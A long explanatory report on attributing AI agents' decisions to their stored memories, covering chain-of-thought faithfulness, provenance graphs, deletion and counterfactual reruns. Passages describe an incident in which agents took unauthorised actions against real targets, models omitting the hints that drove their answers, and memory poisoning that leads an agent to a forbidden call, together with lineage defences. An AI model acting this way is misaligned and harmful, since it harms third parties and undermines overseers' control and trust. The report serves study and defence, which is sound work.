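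The script isn't a perfect standard either, since it reads logs without rerunning anything. But the totals agreed better than the individual labels. The script and both judges each attributed between 62% and 81% of the failures to ranking and form combined. An engineer could reasonably use these totals to choose which part of a memory system to improve, but they wouldn't settle a customer's dispute over one decision, because the label on her case might change with the judge.

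### Asking the agent for its reasons

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. If the shop's agent wrote "past refunds for late parcels earned five stars, so I'll issue one", that would seem to show which memories led to the refund.

In the best-known test of such statements, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Training that rewarded only correct answers raised the rate at first, but the rate then levelled off.

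A recalled memory, like a hint, is text in the prompt that can change a decision. An agent could therefore issue a refund because of M-087 and write only that the parcel was late. The percentages were measured on models that are now old and shouldn't be applied to current ones. But the order of the experiment is still worth copying. Chen and colleagues first established by comparison that the hint had changed the answer, and only then looked at the explanation.

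A model's answer can also leave out information that the model holds internally, which Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) call a "knows-but-won't-say" gap. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, they asked small open models to name the faulty step in other agents' runs. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside the model as it processes each step. On runs averaging nine steps, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters named the right step at most 14% of the time, while the probe on the same model found it 48% of the time.

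The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on labelled runs, while the model had to answer without training. Xu and Gao's word classifier shows how well a method trained this way can do without understanding the run. The model was also asked to diagnose another agent, not to report its own reasons. So the result supports the modest conclusion that a wrong answer from a model doesn't prove it lacks the relevant information.

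### Citations that fit and citations that report a cause

Some agents cite a source for each statement, and a shop could require its agent to cite the memory behind each action. But a cited text can support a statement without having influenced it.

The usual way of producing citations doesn't prevent this. In *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang et al., 2025), the model writes a statement and then predicts which sentences to cite for it, so it can cite a sentence that fits the statement well but had no effect on it. In the parcel case, an agent influenced by the ratings might cite a record confirming that the courier had lost the parcel, because that looks like a good reason for a refund.

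Chuang and colleagues test for influence by removing text. Let $C$ be all the source text, $E$ the cited part and $r$ the statement. They compute two scores:

$$\text{drop} = \log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E),$$

$$\text{hold} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C).$$

The first score is high if removing the cited text makes the statement less probable, meaning the citation was necessary. The second is high if the statement stays probable with only the cited text, meaning the citation was sufficient. The citation's total score is the sum of the two.

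The refund from the earlier example, with its invented probabilities, can serve as the statement. Its probability is 0.7 with everything in the prompt and 0.2 without M-087, so the drop is $\log(0.7/0.2) \approx 1.25$. If M-087 alone gives a probability of 0.65, the hold is $\log(0.65/0.7) \approx -0.07$, and the total is about 1.18. If the agent instead cites the lost-parcel record, and removing that record leaves the probability at 0.7, the drop is zero. The citation then supports the refund but doesn't identify its cause.

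Chuang and colleagues also used the total to train an 8-billion-parameter model. They had it generate ten candidate citations for each statement, kept the one with the highest total, and trained the model to prefer such choices. Training and selection together raised the average quality of its citations on questions about long documents from 73.8 to 79.1 out of 100, with GPT-4o judging whether the cited sentences supported the statements. The gain shows that rewarding influence can produce citations that fit better, but not how often the trained model's citations identify what led it to make a statement.

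### When a stated belief conflicts with the evidence

A serious incident in 2026 shows why a model's stated reasons need checking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates advanced models for the British government, reported in its *Incident Report* that some agents in a July cybersecurity test took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters. The most serious case involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AISI knew of no resulting harm, but its technical paper, which Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that its targets were real.

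*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, October 2026) examines why Mythos 5 acted as it did. One possible explanation is that the model thought nothing was real. In a related incident, according to Anthropic, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Someone reading only the reasoning might conclude that this mistaken belief caused the model's actions.

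Besides a tendency to disregard or misread evidence of being on the real internet, Anthropic's assessment describes a second possible cause: recklessness, meaning a readiness to do harm to finish a task. A reckless model might have acted the same way even if it had been sure that its targets were real. In that case, its stated belief would not explain its conduct.

To separate the two, an investigator could rerun such a scenario with clearer evidence that the targets are real and compare how often the model acts the same way. A lower rate would suggest that the belief mattered. An unchanged rate would be harder to interpret, because the model might not believe the added evidence. The shop could test M-087 similarly, by changing the memory and rerunning the decision.

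### Explanations as a guide to what to test

Explanations can still be useful because they are easy to obtain and often right, especially when the judge can check its ideas. *Verifying the Verifiers* gave a model a sandbox, an isolated computer where it could run code and tests while deciding whether a failed software task was the agent's fault or the result of a defect in the task. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model's agreement with human labels reached 0.83, compared with 0.93 among human annotators.

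Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, tested whether a diagnosis leads to a working repair. They simulated the back office of an online retailer, where agents handled product recalls, damaged stock and compensation for late deliveries, and selected 62 failures that the agents repeated consistently. Thirteen models read the failed runs, and each proposed one replacement action per run. Canale and Soulis restored the state just before the action to be replaced, substituted the new one and let the original agent continue five times. They also ran five continuations with the original action, to subtract the successes the agent would have had anyway.

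Every model's proposals raised the success rate over the comparison runs, by between 32 and 51 points. Some models ran below their maximum reasoning effort, so their scores may understate what they can do.

These results look much better than Shen and colleagues', but the tasks were different. Shen and colleagues asked where the first mistake was and then measured whether the agent's chances had changed at that step. Canale and Soulis asked for a correction and measured whether it worked. They chose failures from which the agent rarely recovered by itself. A correction can work without revealing the cause. Many of the successful corrections made the agent read a document or an order it had skipped. Making the shop's agent reread its refund policy might prevent the refund without showing that M-087 had encouraged it.

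When a judge model chose the step that most of the other judges had chosen, repairing that step gained 48 points on average, compared with 31 for other steps. An engineer can therefore ask several models and start with the step that most of them choose.

Using the agent's explanation and the judges to choose which memories to test can save a lot of computation. If a prompt holds 20 memories and the engineer wants 50 runs without each one, plus 50 with all of them present, she needs 1,050 runs. If the explanation and two judges together name three memories, testing those takes 200 runs, including the 50 with every memory present. She should also use 100 runs to test two of the unnamed memories, chosen at random, because the models Chen and colleagues studied often didn't mention the hint that had changed their answer.

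## Can a recalled memory be traced back to the experience it came from?

Suppose two judges and the agent all name M-140, the advice to keep customers happy when a delivery is late, as a cause of the refund. Before rewriting that advice, the shop's engineer will want to know where it came from. A manager may have typed it in, the agent may have drawn it from past cases, or a customer may have planted it. A memory's provenance is its recorded origin and the steps that produced it. Software has to save the provenance when it writes the memory, because a one-line lesson rarely contains enough detail to work out later which cases it came from.

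### What to record with each memory

Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Agent Zero Memory*, attach three things to every stored item: an origin (such as a document, a conversation or an inference), a creation time that never changes, and a pointer to the evidence. A lesson that the agent wrote itself needs more, because its evidence consists of other memories. With invented values, the record for M-140 might read:

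| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Text | Keep customers happy when a delivery is late |
| Version | 2 |
| Source | Inferred from past cases |
| Author | The shop's agent |
| Time | 3 March, 18:20 |
| Operation | Merged two lessons |
| Parents | M-140 version 1; M-151 |

The parents of M-140 are the memories the agent produced it from. Each parent has its own record, so the engineer can trace M-140 back to its parents and then to theirs. The records form a graph in which every link runs from a newer memory to an older one.

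*PROV-DM* (2013), published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, defines a general vocabulary for such graphs. It distinguishes entities (here, the memories), activities (summarising or merging) and agents, which are any people, organisations or programs with responsibility for what happened. In these terms, the merge *used* version 1 of M-140 and M-151 and *generated* version 2, which is *attributed to* the shop's agent.

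PROV's most useful contribution here is to separate derivation from use and generation. If an artist mixes some paint that never reaches the canvas, the activity of painting used that paint and generated the picture, but the picture doesn't derive from the paint. Software can log use and generation automatically, since it assembles the prompt and receives the output. Derivation also requires that one text influenced the other, and PROV doesn't specify how to establish that. Wang and colleagues therefore use the term "candidate" link for a path along which content flowed if nobody has recorded whether the evidence supports the claim.

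### Tracing a lesson through a merge

Suppose the agent handled five late parcels in February. In episodes E1 and E2, the courier had lost the parcel and the agent issued a refund. In E3, E4 and E5, it apologised and sent a tracking link. It summarised these five episodes as version 1 of M-140: "Refund a late parcel if the courier has lost it; otherwise apologise and send the link." From two more episodes, E6 and E7, it wrote M-151: "Reply within the hour when a delivery is late." In March, a clean-up routine had a model merge the two lessons into "Keep customers happy when a delivery is late."

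$$\{E_1,\dots,E_5\} \to \text{M-140 v1}, \qquad \{E_6, E_7\} \to \text{M-151}, \qquad \{\text{M-140 v1}, \text{M-151}\} \to \text{M-140 v2}$$

The merge dropped the condition about lost parcels. Whether the engineer can recover it depends on what the software saved:

| What the software saves at the merge | What she can reach from version 2 |
|---|---|
| Links to both lessons, which stay in the store | Both lessons and all seven episodes |
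| Copies of the lessons' own links to episodes | All seven episodes, but not the earlier wording |
| Links to both lessons, but version 2 overwrites version 1 | M-151, E6 and E7 |
| Only the new text | Nothing |

*From Lossy to Verified* (2026) describes a system that keeps the pointers from both the old memory and the new evidence when a model updates a memory. Zhu and Wu, whose company makes a rival product, compared ten other memory systems and concluded that three do not keep a trail back to the source. Mem0 loses the origin of a fact when it updates it, Memobase deletes the raw messages after processing them, and Mastra rewrites its log in place.

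Ordinary bugs can also erase links. In the deployed system that *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes, the merging step rebuilt each guideline's tags from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped any others, including the count of how much earlier material supported the guideline. Another bug counted an item twice whenever the model listed it twice in one merge. The developers now compare the totals before and after merging, and an automated test checks that nothing has gone missing. In the shop's case, merging a lesson based on five episodes with one based on two must produce a lesson with a count of seven. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, provenance is usually the first thing lost in consolidation.

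### Deleting an episode leaves its lessons

Suppose the shop learns that the customer in E1 had received the parcel and lied about it. The engineer deletes E1, but M-140 stays unchanged because it is a separate text that the search can find without E1. To deal with everything in the store that E1 may have affected, she needs its descendants, the memories with a path back to it, including both versions of M-140. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) presents a tool, DeLLM, that keeps such a graph and deletes a message's descendants along with the message.

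Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, measured how much of a deleted message can be recovered when a system doesn't trace the memories derived from it. In their example, Alice tells her assistant her new door code and later asks it to forget the message. By then the code is also in an extracted fact, a summary of the day and a profile entry written from that summary. To test this, the researchers planted secrets in ten long conversations, had a 7-billion-parameter model write memories from them, and then deleted the original messages. An attacker with all the files and current keys could still recover 70 of the 71 secrets. When the system encrypted each item separately and destroyed the keys to the deleted messages, the attacker still recovered 67, because the memories derived from those messages were still readable.

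The paper's own design makes the key to each memory depend on the keys to its parents, so destroying one key makes every descendant unreadable. With this design, the attacker recovered none of them. It works only if the list of parents is complete, so the design treats everything in the model's prompt at the time of writing as a parent, whether or not the model used it.

If the lists are complete, the text of a memory with no path back to E1 can't depend on E1 through the store, because the model wrote it from a prompt that contained neither E1 nor any descendant of E1, and the same holds for each of its ancestors. The proof assumes that incoming messages are independent of one another, which is often false for an agent. For example, if E1 led the agent to offer a refund and the customer wrote back to accept, the reply would enter the store as a new source with no parents, although it would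 not exist without E1.

An existing path shows much less, because long prompts soon give a memory a great many ancestors. If users delete a random share $p$ of all messages, and a memory has $f$ messages behind it, the chance that none of them is among the deleted ones is about

$$(1-p)^f.$$

If a fraction $p = 0.01$ of messages is deleted at random and each memory was written from $f = 4$ messages, the chance that a memory loses none of its sources is $(1-p)^f \approx 0.96$. Ameur and colleagues found that deleting 1% of the messages removed 3.8% of memories when the model wrote from four messages at a time. When it summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, a memory typically had more than a hundred messages behind it, and the same deletion removed 73.0%. An engineer tracing a bad lesson in such a memory would have over a hundred possible sources to check for one sentence.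 Writing memories from short passages keeps that list manageable, and in these tests it also led to better answers.

Software can shorten the list by guessing which parents mattered. Ameur and colleagues tried keeping only the three texts closest in meaning to the new memory, but this rule can omit the text from which the model copied a detail. *LMLineage* (2026) assigns percentages instead. In one recorded session, it traced 72% of a sentence to the user's prompt and 28% to the model's own knowledge. Such figures help an engineer decide what to read first, but they describe how a text was produced and don't show how the agent would have acted without one of its sources.

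### Blocking actions by ancestry

Ancestry is particularly important for poisoned memories, which an adversary plants to steer the agent's later behaviour. Suppose an attacker publishes a page claiming that good shops refund late parcels without asking questions. The agent reads the page and stores a summary. Because the agent wrote the summary itself, checking who wrote it would reveal nothing wrong.

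*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a system that records where each memory came from. Each memory's record holds its author, the time, its parents, a weight for each parent, and digital fingerprints of the source data and the prompt. The author signs the record with a private key, so changing it without that key invalidates the signature. An append-only log keeps a fingerprint of every record. Deleting a memory adds a marker to the log but leaves the original fingerprint, so nobody can remove evidence unnoticed. *Always-On Agents* points out that such records make it hard to honour a genuine request to forget.

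MemLineage then gives each memory a label from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), where a higher number means less trust. A memory $c$ takes the worst label among the parents that had a strong enough connection to it:

$$\text{label}(c) = \max_{p \,\in\, P_c,\; w(p,c) > \tau} \text{label}(p).$$

$P_c$ is the set of parents, $w(p,c)$ is the weight of parent $p$, between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ is a threshold that the operator chooses. The simplest method gives a weight of 1 to everything that was in the prompt when the memory was written. Alternatively, a second model can estimate how much each parent contributed. When the agent proposes a sensitive action, such as a payment, a gate looks up the labels of the memories that led to it and can refuse the action, ask the user, or replace a suspect value with one from a trusted source.

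Ouyang and Hou tested three kinds of attack:

| Protection | Outsider's record | Planted record with a valid signature | Agent's summary of outside text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Signatures only | Blocked | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Signatures and lineage | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

These tests used scripted attacks with no language model, so each cell shows whether the mechanism works as designed, not how often it would work in practice. In small live tests, GPT-5.3-Codex summarised an outside document in one session and recalled the summary in the next. It made the forbidden call in five of 20 trials without protection and in none of 20 with MemLineage. GPT-5.4 mini made the call in two of ten trials without protection and in none of ten with MemLineage. GPT-5.2 never made the call.

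The system can also treat a memory as trusted when it shouldn't, which makes lineage weaker evidence. If a judge gives the first link in a chain of summaries a weight of 0.9, and each later link 0.7 times the previous link's weight, the fifth link has a weight of $0.9 \times 0.7^4 \approx 0.22$. With a threshold of 0.3, the warning disappears at that link and the system treats the fifth summary as trusted. Ouyang and Hou scripted those weights, so it is unknown how fast a real judge's scores would fall. A memory also counts as trusted if the software fails to record its parents. Operators can refuse sensitive actions based on memories without parents, but this also blocks legitimate reminders that users entered directly.

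The gate blocks a payment because of its ancestry, even if the agent would have made the payment without the outside page. That is a reasonable precaution against theft, but an auditor shouldn't count every blocked payment as a case where the page influenced the agent.

### Letting the agent check a lesson against its source

The engineer used the links after the refund. An agent could also use them before acting, to see whether the old cases bear out a lesson. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, built WikiTrace for this purpose. It has three linked layers:

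- An insight is a short lesson with the conditions under which it applies. Each past run yields at most three.
- A compilation summarises why the run succeeded or failed, as far as a model can tell.
- The raw run contains every observation and action.

WikiTrace never merges or edits insights, so each one can be traced to a single run. This avoids the loss of links in the M-140 example but leaves duplicates and contradictions in the store. The agent receives all the insights at the start of a task. It is instructed to open the source when an insight lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed run, and whenever an action fails.

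Lee and colleagues tested it on eight sets of tasks, including household chores, science experiments and customer service, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the main model.

| Memory | Average score | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 9.7% (rerun) |
| Insights alone | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| WikiTrace | 90.2 | 4.5% |

Regression is how often the agent fails tasks that it solved without memory in at least two of three trials. Running the agent again without memory gives a regression of 9.7%, so an agent that fails a task with memory after solving it without memory may have failed by chance.

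WikiTrace scored highest on all eight sets, but reading the sources may not explain its whole lead over insights alone, because the agents with only insights also had no instruction to check them. In the three simulated text worlds, WikiTrace runs that never opened a source still beat the matching runs with insights alone by 0.6 to 12.4 points. The agents in those WikiTrace runs also reported applying 19% to 28% fewer insights, perhaps because the instruction made them more selective. Runs in which the agent opened a source had a larger lead, but the two groups are hard to compare because the agent decided when to open one.

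Lee and colleagues studied how memories do harm by collecting 355 failures across five memory methods. All were on tasks that the agent had solved in all three trials without memory. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared each failed run with a successful one, identified where they first diverged, and assigned a cause to the failure.

| Judge's finding | Failures |
|---|---|
| The agent followed a wrong memory | 70 |
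| It applied a valid memory outside its scope | 41 |
| It misused a valid memory | 45 |
| It followed one memory and missed a better one | 28 |
| No link to a memory | 171 |

In 52% of the failures, the judge linked the outcome to a memory that the agent had followed. Nobody tested these links by removing the memory and running the task again. Lee and colleagues note that the labels describe what the agent states in its reasoning, not what produced the outcome. Some of the 184 failures might have happened anyway, since rerunning without memory also produces failures.

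The sources are more reliable for checking whether a lesson is sound. One stored rule was that a household task involving a lamp ends once the object is beside the lit lamp, but the run it came from contradicts this. Anyone who follows the link to that run can see that the rule lacks support, without knowing whether it ever influenced an agent.

### Does a source label change what the agent does?

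An agent that can see where its memories came from might disregard the doubtful ones. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to source labels. They wrote or adapted 450 tasks in which an agent must choose its next action, and added one labeled statement to each prompt. Between versions of a prompt, they changed only whether the label described the statement's source as trusted and current or as untrusted and external.

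When the statement competed with the correct action, for example by calling for a cancellation instead of an exchange, the trusted and untrusted versions led to different choices in 5.4% of cases, compared with 1.7% when it supported the correct action. Both figures are averages across five open models, which ranged from 0.8% to 15.0% for competing statements.

Switching a competing statement's label from trusted to untrusted turned 4.0% of choices from wrong to right and 1.2% from right to wrong. The untrusted label reduced the statement's effect but didn't eliminate it. The models chose wrongly in 6.7% of cases without any added statement, 9.5% with an untrusted competing one and 12.2% with a trusted one. The prompts also contained a policy on which sources could decide what. When Liao and colleagues removed it, the error rate with an untrusted competing statement rose from 9.5% to 14.9%.

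A correct action can also hide an agent's reliance on a bad source. In one task, the user authorised two bags and an outdated preference specified four. Given both, a small Qwen model chose two, so the old preference made no visible difference. When Liao and colleagues removed the user's authorisation, the model chose four, and when they removed the old preference as well, it went back to two.

The rates come from prompts that Liao and colleagues designed to mix good and bad evidence, so they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. Their label was also a line of text, while real memories may be placed in a separate part of the prompt, and models can respond differently to the same words depending on where they appear.

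Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, studied that difference. They inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In some versions, they also repeated the claim, character for character, in a user's message, a tool's result or a block marked as memory. This made models more likely to name and reject the error. In ten of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these placements produced a statistically significant increase, and the largest gains ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. One Qwen model rejected the claim 17% of the time when it appeared only in its reasoning, and 70% of the time when it also appeared as a memory. Repeating the claim within the reasoning added only about seven points, so a second copy alone doesn't explain the gain.

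In a separate test, models adopted a wrong claim from a user, tool or memory in at most 3.3% of cases. When the prompt told one model to treat the memory as true and not verify it, the rate rose to 70%. So one sentence elsewhere in the prompt can change whether a model questions or accepts the same memory block. The experiments used 30 problems per setting, and the main comparison used only problems on which the model had failed to correct itself. A model could also check every claim against the problem itself, though some of the logic puzzles took several steps of reasoning. A shop's agent may have no way to check that customers like refunds, as it can check a multiplication. The models often reached the right answer without mentioning the error, so moving the claim mainly changed whether they pointed it out.

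An agent's lessons routinely change roles in this way. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) describes how an agent can write down an unchecked claim and later receive it back, still unverified, as a tool result with an identifier and a timestamp. According to the study, a change in behaviour should not be attributed to the role alone, because a tool result also differs from ordinary text in format and position.

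If the shop shows provenance labels to its agent, those labels become part of the prompt and can affect the decision. The retrieval log should then include them, and anyone rerunning the decision should keep them the same unless they want to test the labels.

For the late parcel, the graph leads from M-140 to seven episodes, two of which involved parcels the courier had lost. The engineer can now restore the missing condition, and she knows which other memories to review if one of those episodes proves false. But M-140 would have had the same ancestors if the agent had sent this customer a tracking link, so its provenance can't show whether it contributed to the refund.

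## What does removing a memory and rerunning the decision show?

The shop can test whether a memory contributed to the late-parcel refund by removing the memory and rerunning the decision, a method called counterfactual removal. The engineer restores the situation just before the agent replied, runs the decision many times with the memory and many times without it, and compares how often the agent gives a refund. She needs many runs because the model samples its output. She also has to keep everything else the same, which is often difficult.

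She starts with M-087, the record of two refunds that earned five stars. She could remove it in several ways, and each can produce a different refund rate.

### Three ways to take a memory away

According to the log, the prompt contained M-212, M-087 and M-140. M-305, the rule that a refund requires the courier to confirm a loss, came fourth and just missed the prompt. Suppose also that M-087 summarises E1 and E2, the two February cases that also went into M-140. The engineer has three options, shown here with invented refund rates:

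| What she removes | Memories the model then reads | Refund rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | M-212, M-087, M-140 | 0.80 |
| M-087 from the prompt | M-212, M-140 | 0.30 |
| M-087 from the store, followed by a new search | M-212, M-140, M-305 | 0.10 |
| E1 and E2 from the agent's whole history | M-212, a different M-140, M-305 | 0.05 |

Cutting M-087 from the prompt isolates the effect of its text on this decision, given the other two memories. Deleting M-087 from the store also frees a place in the prompt for M-305, the refund rule, which causes part of the fall to 0.10. The engineer should expect a rate of 0.10 if she deletes M-087 for good, but she should use 0.30 to work out how much M-087 encouraged the refund.

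Rebuilding the history also changes the memories that the agent wrote from the removed ones. Without E1 and E2, the agent would have written M-140 from cases in which it apologised and sent a tracking link, so M-140 would contain different advice. Rerunning the decision with the rebuilt history shows whether the refund would have happened if the agent had never recorded those two cases. This test suits an investigator who suspects that someone planted an episode, because a planted episode may have affected other memories before anyone noticed it.

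Deletion from the store often tests nothing. When Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, randomly dropped memories from a store, the search returned the same set as before in 52.2% of cases. On LongMemEval, a set of questions about long chat histories, the search never found 54% of the memories needed for the answers. An agent behaves the same with or without a memory that it never retrieves, so the measured effect is zero however useful the memory might have been. Behnam and Wang write the effect of having memory $m$ in the store, for a query $q$, as a product:

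$$U(m \mid q) = P(m \in R \mid q) \times U_R(m \mid q).$$

$P(m \in R \mid q)$ is the chance that the search retrieves $m$, and $U_R(m \mid q)$ is the difference $m$ makes once it is in the prompt. If their product is zero because the search does not retrieve $m$, that result is correct for an inquiry into one past refund, but misleading for an engineer choosing which memories to delete permanently.

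Behnam and Wang therefore reserved some places in the prompt for memories drawn at random, so that every candidate appeared there sometimes. This raised their score for identifying which memories were needed from 0.54 to 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On another set of conversations, the score was 0.78 when they estimated each memory's effect separately for each question, and 0.58 when they averaged over questions. A memory that matters for one decision may be irrelevant to the next, so a single influence score for M-087 would not show which decisions it affected.

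Deleting a record can have a very different effect from rebuilding the history without it. In *Forgetting Without Restarting*, Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied agents that learned mid-session that a user wanted to avoid a certain provider. The user then withdrew the preference, and the agent had to choose between that provider and a nearly equivalent one.

| What they did about the old preference | Agent avoided the provider |
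|---|---|
| Deleted the stored record | 100% |
| Removed the original text but kept the agent's summary | 80% |
| Replayed the session from just before the preference arrived | 32% |
| Ran an agent that had never seen it | 32% |

Deleting the record changed nothing because the preference remained elsewhere in the session, for example in the agent's own summary. The agent didn't mention the preference in any of these conditions, so a search of its replies would not have found it.

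If an item enters at step $\tau$ of a session with $T$ steps, an exact rebuild has to redo up to $T - \tau + 1$ steps. It also assumes that messages from outside would have stayed the same. Yao and colleagues exclude replies from people who would have answered differently, but the shop can't avoid such replies. If the agent had not refunded the customers in E1 and E2, they would have written different messages. The engineer can rebuild the agent's notes, but she has to guess what the customers would have written.

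### What to put in the gap

Cutting M-087 also makes the prompt shorter and changes its layout, and either could affect the agent. In the ReasoningBank tests in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, deleting lessons hurt performance but replacing them with symbols mostly didn't. The engineer can check for such effects by putting something in M-087's place:

| Replacement | Example |
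|---|---|
| Blank | The heading stays, with nothing under it |
| Length-matched | Neutral filler with the same number of tokens |
| Irrelevant | "Two ferns repotted; both plants grew new leaves" |
| Contradictory | "Two late parcels refunded; both customers gave one star" |

If the refund rate is 0.30 with a blank, with filler and with the ferns, the content of M-087 probably made the difference.

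Irrelevant text can have effects of its own. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how placing different sentences before "The capital of Germany is" changed a model's logit for "Berlin", the score that the model converts into a probability.

| Text placed first | Change in the score for "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
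| "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| A longer sentence about computers | −2.3 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

A fall of 1.1 in the score for "Berlin" cuts its odds to about a third if the other words' scores stay the same. The longer sentence about computers lowered the score almost as much as the false statement about Munich. These numbers come from one illustrative query, and the study used open models of modest size, so they won't apply to a shop's agent. But they show why one irrelevant replacement isn't enough. An engineer who tries several can see whether their effects are similar.

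Results from larger systems vary. *VibeMemBench* replaced the useful experience given to three coding models with four sentences about dumplings, the weather and a cat. The models' success rates were 0.7 to 3.4 points lower than with no memory, a difference that could be due to chance. The sentences were not matched in length to the experience they replaced.

*When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?* (2026) tested meaningless filler text in a driving simulation. The filler was as long as the text that one memory system added, about 1,000 tokens per decision in total. On a merging task, the agent scored 0.800 with the filler, higher than with no memory or with either of two real memory systems. Someone who compares a memory system only with an agent that has no memory could therefore credit the memories with a gain that meaningless text also produces.

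The choice of baseline can also decide whether an effect is visible. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) examined which news outlets six models cited, and used a memory about houseplants as a placebo. On average, the houseplant memory caused no detectable change compared with no memory. A memory identifying the user as a Democrat shifted citations to the left compared with the houseplant memory, but the comparison with no memory was inconclusive. Averages can also hide a sensitive model. One of the six cited right-leaning outlets 20 points more often with the houseplant memory, although this may be chance given the number of comparisons.

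The evidence is clearest when different replacements for a memory have similar effects. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) split each run into copies at the point where the agent had to rely on its saved notes. Blanking the notes lowered the success rate by 14.1 points on average, and replacing them with notes of the same length from another task lowered it by 11.5. Both changes reduced success in all four test environments. Since the second change kept the length and general form of the notes, their specific content must account for much of the loss.

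Replacing a memory with one that contradicts it usually has a large effect. But if the one-star version of M-087 lowers the refund rate from 0.80 to 0.05, the drop combines the loss of the five-star record with a new push against refunds, so it overstates what M-087 contributed. The one-star version is more useful for testing whether the agent responds to the ratings or only to the mention of refunds.

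### Comparing with a harmless edit

Replacing even a few words can change a model's answer for reasons other than their meaning. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model's answer changed in 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased a sentence without changing its meaning, the answer changed in 14.1%. The difference between the two rates is small enough to be chance, so the first result alone doesn't show that the model is sensitive to gender.

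They recommend comparing every targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the tokens. When this comparison was applied to an earlier study of medical decisions, only five of 120 tests remained statistically significant. The same method still detected a clear gender bias in a test where a model guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

For M-087, the engineer could reword the record as "On two occasions we refunded a late parcel, and each time the customer rated us five stars." If the refund rate stays near 0.80, she has more reason to think it fell to 0.30 because the content was missing. If the paraphrase alone lowers the rate to 0.45, the agent is so sensitive to wording that she can't conclude much from a single version of the prompt, and she should average over several paraphrases.

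### Does deletion create an unnatural prompt?

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, rejects removal because it can put a system in a state it would never reach by itself, where its behaviour may reveal little about how it normally behaves. Mahale prefers resampling, which means letting the system redo a step under its usual rules and comparing the outcomes.

The objection applies more to some memories than to others, depending on what the edited prompt looks like. An agent with few relevant records will often receive two memories instead of three, so removing one may leave an ordinary prompt. The prompt is stranger if its list jumps from item 1 to item 3, or if a later memory refers to "the refunds above" when there are none. The engineer can renumber the list and check for such references. She can also let the next-ranked memory fill the gap, as the software would,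 provided she reports that she measured the effect of replacing the memory rather than only removing it.

Resampling can't measure the effect of a step that can have only one result. Redoing the step returns that result every time, so the measured effect is exactly zero however much the step mattered. Mahale calls such a zero "the absence of a measurement". Many memory searches return the same records whenever the query and the store are the same, so resampling the search would never remove M-087. The random places in Behnam and Wang's design solve this problem, but a shop that used them with real customers would sometimes give its agent worse memories.

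### How many runs are enough?

Suppose the engineer cuts M-087 from the prompt and runs the decision 20 times each way. The agent issues a refund in 16 of 20 runs with the memory and in 6 of 20 without it. The estimated difference is $0.80 - 0.30 = 0.50$. An approximate 95% interval is

$$0.50 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{20} + \frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{20}} \approx 0.50 \pm 0.27,$$

or 0.23 to 0.77. Forty runs are enough to show that M-087 makes this refund more likely, but not whether its effect is moderate or very large.

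Smaller effects need many more runs. Suppose removing M-140 lowers the refund rate from 0.80 to 0.70. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall with a test at the 5% significance level, she needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.70 \times 0.30)}{(0.80 - 0.70)^2} \approx 290$$

runs with the memory and 290 without it. The squared difference in the denominator makes small effects expensive: halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs.

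To test ten memories this way, she can compare each one against the same 290 baseline runs, so she needs 11 sets of 290, or 3,190 runs. Ten tests also give her ten chances of a false alarm. If she lowers the significance level to 0.5% for each memory to compensate, she needs about 490 runs per set, or about 5,400 in total. That is a lot for one refund, though it may be reasonable for a refused insurance claim.

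Some methods use far fewer reruns. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) withholds one piece of information at a time and samples four answers without it. If the original answer agrees with the information and few of the four do, the method labels the information influential. If many of the four also agree, it labels the information non-influential, and it leaves cases in between undecided. Four samples per test take little enough compute to label a large collection of examples, but the result is noisy for a single decision. If the true refund rate without M-087 is 0.30, four runs will contain no refunds 24% of the time and two or more 35% of the time, so the label would often depend on chance.

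The method also counts information as non-influential if it reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway. That is a sensible definition of dependence, but the method, like every removal test, doesn't show whether the model used the information while producing its answer.

### Did this refund need the memory?

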